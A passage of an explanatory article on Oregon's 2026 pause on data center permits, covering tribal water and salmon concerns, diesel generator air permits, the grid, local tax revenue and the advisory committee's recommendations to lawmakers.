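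Eric Quaempts, natural resources director for the Confederated Tribes of the Umatilla Indian Reservation, told the committee that water is the first of his people's traditional foods, served at the beginning and end of a meal. He said governments should manage rivers and groundwater together because they are connected. Spreading wastewater on fields could therefore affect fish as well as wells, since shallow groundwater can carry pollutants to a nearby stream. Cochran and colleagues note that under the Clean Water Act, this can count as the equivalent of discharging directly into the stream.

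The Columbia River Inter-Tribal Fish Commission, which represents the four tribes on fisheries, wants companies to disclose the chemicals they store and take part in planning for spills along the river. It also recommends that agencies ask how much water a data center returns, what is in it, and what happens when the river is low. These requests are not evidence that a data center has already polluted a salmon stream.

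The commission has a more developed argument about electricity. Dams warm the river, block habitat and kill some young salmon in their turbines. To protect the fish, operators spill some water over the dams instead of using it to generate power. In a power emergency, they may spill less to produce more electricity. According to the Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee's *Session 4* (2026), the commission's representatives said fish protections had been interrupted many times in the past five years to keep the grid reliable. They warned that growing demand from data centers would make such emergencies more likely.

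Saving water with chillers can therefore harm fish too, because the extra electricity comes from a grid that depends on the dams. Ed Sheets, a consultant who presented with the commission, said large users should cut their demand during emergencies and peak periods to protect the grid and the fish.

Lisa Ganuelas, a trustee of the Umatilla Tribes, raised the same conflict between water and electricity. She asked planners to consider the next seven generations, including the tribes' future need for water and power. She told the committee that its session did not count as formal consultation, and asked for direct talks between the tribes' government, the governor and the relevant state agencies.

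## Does a permit pause relieve these pressures, and what does it cost?

The permit pause delays new data centers, which postpones their demand for power and water. It doesn't change electricity rates, determine who pays for power lines or reduce the water that existing data centers use. Its main benefit is that lawmakers can set rules before companies commit to more projects. Eastern Oregon bears most of the cost, though the largest estimates of that cost come from Amazon and from local governments that want the pause lifted.

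### Why a data center needs an air permit

Large data centers can't risk losing power, so operators install enough diesel generators to run a whole site through an outage. In the presentation *Data Center Air Quality Permitting*, DEQ regional manager Loyd (2026) counted 2,482 large generators at 39 campuses. Together they can produce 6,328 MW, about four times the average power that Oregon's data centers draw. Operators size their backup for the highest load a site might reach, and probably add spares.

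If all these generators ran often, a campus could emit more than 100 tons a year of a pollutant such as nitrogen oxides and face much stricter federal rules. DEQ's permits keep each campus below that level by limiting the generators' hours or fuel. A company needs the permit before it can build.

The limits mainly cover routine use. Outside emergencies, operators can run a generator for up to 100 hours a year, and most permits allow less. They typically test each one for 30 minutes every two weeks, or 13 hours a year, plus an annual load test. Courtney Lee of Amazon Web Services gave lawmakers a close figure of 12 hours a year in September, according to OPB. Jim Doherty, the former Morrow County commissioner, believes Amazon runs its generators far more than that. DEQ should be able to check, because operators have to keep records.

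DEQ doesn't regulate how long generators run in an emergency, when they would pollute most, as long as the campus emits less than 100 tons for the year. An hour-long outage across the Lower Umatilla Basin could cause as much pollution as 38,000 semi-trucks driving for an hour, according to *Why data centers pose an outsized threat to Eastern Oregon’s air quality* (Ehrlich, 2026). Most existing data centers use engines without pollution controls, according to Oregon DEQ's *Tier 4 Streamlined Data Center Permit*. In 2025 the agency began offering a faster permit to companies that install filters and catalysts, but it had issued none by July 2026. The pause now stops it from issuing that permit to new data centers.

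### How well the permits match the concerns

| Concern | Who can act on it directly | What the permit pause does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Winter power shortages | Utilities, BPA and the PUC | Delays some new demand |
| Household bills | The PUC and local utility boards | Changes no rate |
| Water supply | Cities, ports and the Oregon Water Resources Department | Delays new use, leaves existing use alone |
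| Wastewater | DEQ, cities and ports | Stops new permits, leaves existing ones in force |
| Diesel exhaust | DEQ | Stops permits for new generators |

The pause is best suited to addressing diesel exhaust and wastewater, because DEQ regulates both. But it does nothing about the nitrate already in household wells, and it could delay improvements. If a city needs to change its wastewater permit to treat or reuse water from its data centers, DEQ may have to set the application aside.

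A data center's air permit also limits greenhouse gases, but only from its generators, not from the power plants that supply its electricity. In 2025 every data center in Oregon emitted less than 2,500 metric tons on site, DEQ's reporting threshold. Gas plants supplying a data center with a steady 100 MW would emit roughly 350,000 metric tons a year, assuming 0.4 tons per megawatt-hour.

The pause saves almost no power or water while it lasts. Large data centers usually take more than a year to build, so a project that DEQ would have approved this winter would probably not have opened before July 2027. Any savings would come after the pause, in the months when a delayed data center would otherwise have been running.

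DEQ's records allow a rough estimate of how much demand is waiting. According to Loyd, backup capacity at Oregon's data centers grew from 3,740 MW in 2022 to 5,881 MW in 2025, or about 710 MW a year. At that pace, a pause of almost nine months would hold up about 520 MW of generators. Statewide, data centers draw an average of about 0.27 MW for each megawatt of backup, so the delayed demand would be about 140 MW. Even if the new data centers eventually used as much power as their generators can supply, it would be 520 MW.

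The delayed demand is 2–6% of the shortfall that E3 estimated for the Northwest in 2030, before counting power projects in development. Most of the delayed data centers could be open by 2030 anyway, so the pause alone would do little to prevent a shortage. The pause could matter more to a single substation or a town's water system, where one data center can use up the remaining capacity.

### Which projects are waiting

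Amazon's proposed facility in Boardman is the clearest case. DEQ opened public comment on its air permit in early September, about five weeks before Kotek's letter, so the application had already reached the stage where staff now stop work. The final decision was up to DEQ's director, Leah Feldon, according to Oregon Rural Action's statement in The Corvallis Advocate.

Because staff are still drafting permits for earlier-stage projects, several applications could be ready for public comment when the pause ends. Residents of Morrow and Umatilla counties, who have asked for more say on the Boardman permit, might then have to respond to several projects at once.

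The pause doesn't affect data centers that already have permits, and it may not affect small ones either. Loyd's 39 campuses are in Hillsboro, The Dalles, central Oregon and the Boardman, Hermiston and Umatilla area. None is in Portland. The city has many small network sites, but they presumably have too few generators to need the same permit.

Before the permit pause, local officials had expected little disruption. David Sykes, chair of the Morrow County commission, told OPB in September that the state could do what it liked with its own land but that counties should decide about private property. Kotek's October letter applied to projects on private land that her September order had not covered.

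### Why supporters want to wait

Companies have a reason to move quickly when they expect stricter rules. Kotek signed a law in 2026 that paused state tax breaks for data centers from June 6. Before that date, eight companies filed 17 applications for tax breaks at 11 sites in Hillsboro, according to Daily Tidings' *Major Oregon Data Center Lawsuit Challenges Hillsboro Tax Breaks Worth Millions*. Some of those breaks could waive hundreds of millions of dollars in taxes over decades. The state's largest teachers' union, the conservation group 1000 Friends of Oregon and others have sued over the approvals, Philomath News reported.

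Kotek gave no such warning in October. Shannon Kellogg, a vice president of Amazon Web Services, complained that she had issued the directive "abruptly, without meaningful stakeholder engagement", according to OPB. That is a fair criticism of how she made the decision, but several months' notice would probably have brought a rush of permit applications like the one in Hillsboro.

The value of a pause depends on which rules come next. If lawmakers restrict where companies can build, or reduce tax breaks only for future projects, a pause would stop data centers that could otherwise escape the change by getting their permits first. It matters less for rules that also cover existing data centers, such as monthly water reports. PGE and Pacific Power already have rules that make new data centers pay most of their own electricity costs. The argument for waiting to protect other customers' bills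 is stronger in the territory of consumer-owned utilities, where the state has no such rules and Amazon wants to build.

New York's order pauses approvals that were pending or incomplete on July 14, 2026, until the state finishes an environmental review of data centers' energy demand, water use and air pollution, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Companies there don't know when the pause will end, but the state should have the review's findings by then. Oregon's pause has a set end date in July, but lawmakers may not have agreed on rules by that time.

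### Whether projects would move to other states

A company that gives up on Oregon could build in Washington or Idaho. Oregon would then avoid the water use, wastewater and diesel exhaust, but the data center would still draw on the same regional power supply. In a cold spell, 100 MW of demand in Washington adds as much to the Northwest's shortage as 100 MW in Boardman. The co-chairs of the governor's Oregon Data Center Advisory Committee said in May that energy is a regional issue that state borders don't confine. A pause in Oregon relieves the region's grid only if companies wait, build less or leave the Northwest.

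A nine-month delay alone seems unlikely to drive many projects away, because companies already wait years for power lines and moving means finding new land, power and water. In the statement, Kellogg did not name a project that Amazon would move. Permanent rules could have a larger effect. In May an industry representative told Samayoa that the PUC's terms for PGE's data centers were among the "most extreme versions of protective mechanisms" he had seen, and that Oregon needed to stay competitive with its neighbors.

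Those neighbors may not remain much easier for data centers. Washington's governor also convened a group to study data centers, and it too favored making them cover their full energy system costs, according to the Washington State Department of Revenue's *Data Center Workgroup* (2025). If both states adopt similar rules, companies will have less to gain by building in Washington instead of Oregon.

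A pause can also leave a utility with equipment that nobody is using yet. If a utility has spent $130 million on lines for a 100 MW data center, at an annual cost of 10% of that amount, a nine-month delay would leave it with about $10 million of costs and no new customer to help cover them. That is less than 0.3% of annual revenue for PGE, but a small cooperative would find it much harder to absorb.

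Who pays during the pause depends on the contract. If the data center's minimum payments have already started, it has to keep making them even though it can't open. If they start only when service begins, other customers may have to cover the shortfall. A company could also argue that a state order excuses it from paying. The risk to other customers grows if the project never goes ahead, so a long moratorium would be riskier for them than this pause.

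### What Amazon and eastern Oregon stand to lose

Kellogg said the pause would "eliminate thousands of construction jobs, hundreds of onsite operational jobs" and halt billions of dollars in planned investment. The amount of investment is plausible. Amazon Web Services (2026) says it spent $54.8 billion on data center infrastructure in eastern Oregon between 2012 and 2025, an average of $3.9 billion a year. At that rate, it would spend nearly $3 billion in nine months.

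But projects that already have permits can continue, so the pause doesn't stop all of that spending. Much of the cost of a data center is for servers, which create little local work. And if Amazon builds in late 2027 what it would have built in early 2027, Oregon gets the investment later rather than losing it. For construction workers, though, a gap between projects can mean months without pay or a move to another state.

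Permanent jobs are a smaller part of the economic case. Amazon says its investment in data centers supports the equivalent of 9,500 full-time jobs in eastern Oregon, but that figure includes jobs in the wider local economy. An unconfirmed estimate puts operating jobs at all the state's data centers at about 2,630.

Umatilla's city council declared an emergency on October 20 over the threat of financial loss. City officials estimated that the pause would cost $2.5 million a year in tax payments and $12 million in water infrastructure improvements, according to OPB. In a November petition to Umatilla County, the city said more than $1.2 billion in investment was at risk.

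The $1.2 billion is private spending that companies were still negotiating, and most of it would never have reached a public budget. If the pause delayed the $2.5 million in annual payments to Umatilla by nine months, the city would lose about $1.9 million. It would lose the full amounts only if the companies gave up. City manager Dave Stockdale argued that the city shouldn't have to wait to act until companies abandon investments, according to OPB's *Oregon counties, cities say data center moratorium could cost them millions* (2026). Mary Cahill, a resident, asked at the same meeting whether Umatilla had come to depend too much on the industry's money.

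Some parts of the state depend on that money far more than others. According to unconfirmed figures, data centers account for about 32% of property tax in Morrow County but only 1.2% in Washington County, although both have many data centers. Washington County also has Intel, many other businesses and far more homes to tax. This helps explain why Hillsboro's leaders have welcomed a slowdown while eastern Oregon's are fighting one. The pause delays new revenue but doesn't remove the tax that existing data centers pay.

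#### The tax breaks

Oregon also gives up far more property tax from data centers than it collects. Data centers paid $60.2 million in the most recent tax year on record and received about $450 million in relief, according to an Oregonian analysis of county records cited in The Portland Focal's *Oregon Data Center Advisers Urge End to Secrecy, Farmland Loss* (2026). The year is probably 2025–26, since Focal News dates the $450 million to "last year".

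On those figures, data centers paid about 12% of what they would have owed without the relief. Doherty made a similar estimate when he complained to OPB that companies were "paying you 10 cents on the dollar" and then presenting donations as generosity. If the estimate of 2,630 operating jobs is right, the relief comes to about $170,000 per job each year. That figure doesn't account for construction and supplier jobs, or for other payments companies make to local governments.

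Not all of the $450 million is lost revenue, because some data centers would not have come to Oregon without the tax breaks and others would have been smaller. Still, the comparison weakens the claim that each delayed project is a large loss to the public. Under generous tax breaks, a town may get only a small share of a project's value for many years, while its power lines and water system must serve the project from the start.

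### What the advisory committee recommended

Kotek paused permits without an official estimate of the costs and benefits. The Corvallis Advocate's *Key Oregon Data Center Report Raises More Questions than Answers* (2026) reports that her advisory committee's September draft had "more considerations than conclusions" because she had recently told the committee to compile what it had learned instead.

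The final report of December 2 is much more definite. It says that rising demand for data centers threatens to use up Oregon's limited resources at an unsustainable scale and speed, according to McNamara (2026), in *State Advisers Urge Oregon to Cut Data Center Tax Breaks in Half*. Its main recommendations address specific concerns:

| Concern | Recommendation |
| --- | --- |
| Power shortages | Large data centers cut their demand when regional use spikes |
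| Emissions from electricity | New data centers use 100% clean energy, and existing ones switch over four years |
| Cost of the grid | Data centers help pay for grid upgrades |
| Water | Data centers report their intake, consumption and wastewater every month, and forecast their long-term demand |
| Diesel exhaust | Generators use renewable diesel by 2028, and operators phase out all diesel generators by 2029 |
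| Local revenue | The state halves tax breaks for future projects and charges a fee for schools |

The committee also recommends keeping data centers off the most valuable farmland and creating an industry-funded state office to oversee them. None of its recommendations takes effect unless lawmakers or agencies act.

#### Power and the grid

Sylvan Energy Analytics' estimates for a repeat of January 2024 suggest that cutting demand at peak times would do the most to prevent blackouts. The rule's value would depend on how long it could require data centers to cut back. Four hours of cuts would help on a cold morning, but Sylvan's scenario required more than nine days.

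The proposal to phase out diesel would make such long cuts harder, because it would remove the generators that could keep a data center running. But operators already can't rely on them for this. Loyd explains that most permits don't allow "dispatch", which means running generators to relieve the grid rather than during an outage, and that those that do limit it to 50 hours a year. Federal regulations define this use, so DEQ probably can't raise the limit on its own. Without diesel, data centers would need another long-lasting backup source, or would have to move their work or shut down.

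The clean energy requirement would close the gap in Oregon's 2021 climate law, which doesn't cover consumer-owned utilities. It would also require a lot of construction. Supplying the 14 TWh that Oregon's data centers used in 2025 would take about 4.6 GW of wind turbines running at an average of 35% of capacity, which is half the renewable capacity that the Northwest Power and Conservation Council wants the whole region to add by 2032. Some data centers already buy clean power, so less new capacity would be needed.

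Clean energy rules don't necessarily prevent shortages. A company can buy enough wind power to match its yearly use and still need power from other plants during a calm, freezing week. To help in winter, a rule would have to require clean power during the hours when data centers use it.

A grid fund would bring in new money, but its effect on household bills would depend on which utilities it covered. PGE and Pacific Power already have ways to charge data centers for new lines. The fund would make more difference in places like Morrow and Umatilla counties, or if it paid for regional lines that no single utility would build. Amazon says it will pay the full energy costs of its data centers, including new power plants and grid upgrades. A law would make that commitment enforceable and extend it to other companies.

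#### Water and secrecy

Monthly water reports would give Oregon the statewide total it lacks and help DEQ and cities plan for wastewater. Reporting doesn't limit water use, but before signing an agreement, a city could use the forecasts to decide whether it can serve another data center.

The committee would ban public agencies from signing non-disclosure agreements that hide the use of public resources, and require companies to name their ultimate parent company in permit applications. A law that banned only new agreements could leave some information secret into the 2030s. According to OPB, the existing agreements that Oregon Rural Action found in eastern Oregon renew automatically every three years and stay in force for five years after either side ends them.

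#### Taxes

News reports differ on the tax proposal. McNamara and Focal News describe a 50% cut in the tax breaks, while a later article in The Portland Focal describes halving their duration, currently 5 to 15 years or more. The reports also differ on whether the school fee is 30% of the full tax or of only the waived part.

How much a company would pay depends on how the state halves the tax break and calculates the school fee. Suppose a data center would owe $10 million a year without the break but now pays nothing. If the state waived only half the tax, the company would pay $5 million. A school fee of 30% of the full tax would add $3 million, for a total of $8 million, while a fee of 30% of the waived half would add $1.5 million, for a total of $6.5 million. If the state instead halved only the break's duration, the company would owe just the school fee in the early years.

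The committee would also end tax breaks on replacement computers. Since operators replace servers every few years, this could eventually raise more money than the 50% cut. That cut is for future projects, so it wouldn't quickly reduce the tax relief existing data centers receive. It also wouldn't supply any power or water. It would make Oregon less attractive to build in, which could slow growth, and it would give communities more money to deal with the effects.

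### What lawmakers may do in 2027

Margaret Hoffmann, the committee's co-chair, told Focal News that Oregon needs to send "a clear market signal" about the standards companies must meet. Lawmakers would have to pass reforms by about March 20 to meet Kotek's 60-day target. Kotek has also asked them for a statewide moratorium, according to Willamette Week (2026). Newsberg (2026) reported that in August committee members had avoided calling for one, and neither McNamara nor Focal News lists one among the final recommendations.

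Kaleb Lay of Oregon Rural Action said pausing permits is not enough and the state needs new laws. Sam Diaz, who directs 1000 Friends of Oregon, urged lawmakers to end the tax breaks completely and spend the money on public infrastructure such as high-speed rail. Amazon says it will keep arguing for policies that "support responsible growth". In a poll by DHM Research, two thirds of Oregon voters supported a pause on new data centers for AI, and nearly three quarters opposed property tax incentives for data centers of any kind.

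OPB reported that lawmakers expect a wide range of bills, many of them in response to the committee. Representative Mark Gamba, who chairs the House climate and energy committee, began gathering information from regulators and companies in September. Lawmakers will also have to decide what to do about the tax breaks they paused in 2026 and whether to consider the three-year halt that four Democrats have proposed.

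Even if lawmakers meet Kotek's deadline, detailed rules may not be ready when the permit pause ends. After the POWER Act passed in 2025, the PUC took until May 2026 to settle the terms for PGE and until November for Pacific Power. A law passed in March 2027 would leave agencies little more than three months before July. Lawmakers could write the most important standards into the law itself, extend the pause, or let DEQ issue permits on the condition that data centers meet the new rules later. The Umatilla court case could also end the pause before lawmakers decide.
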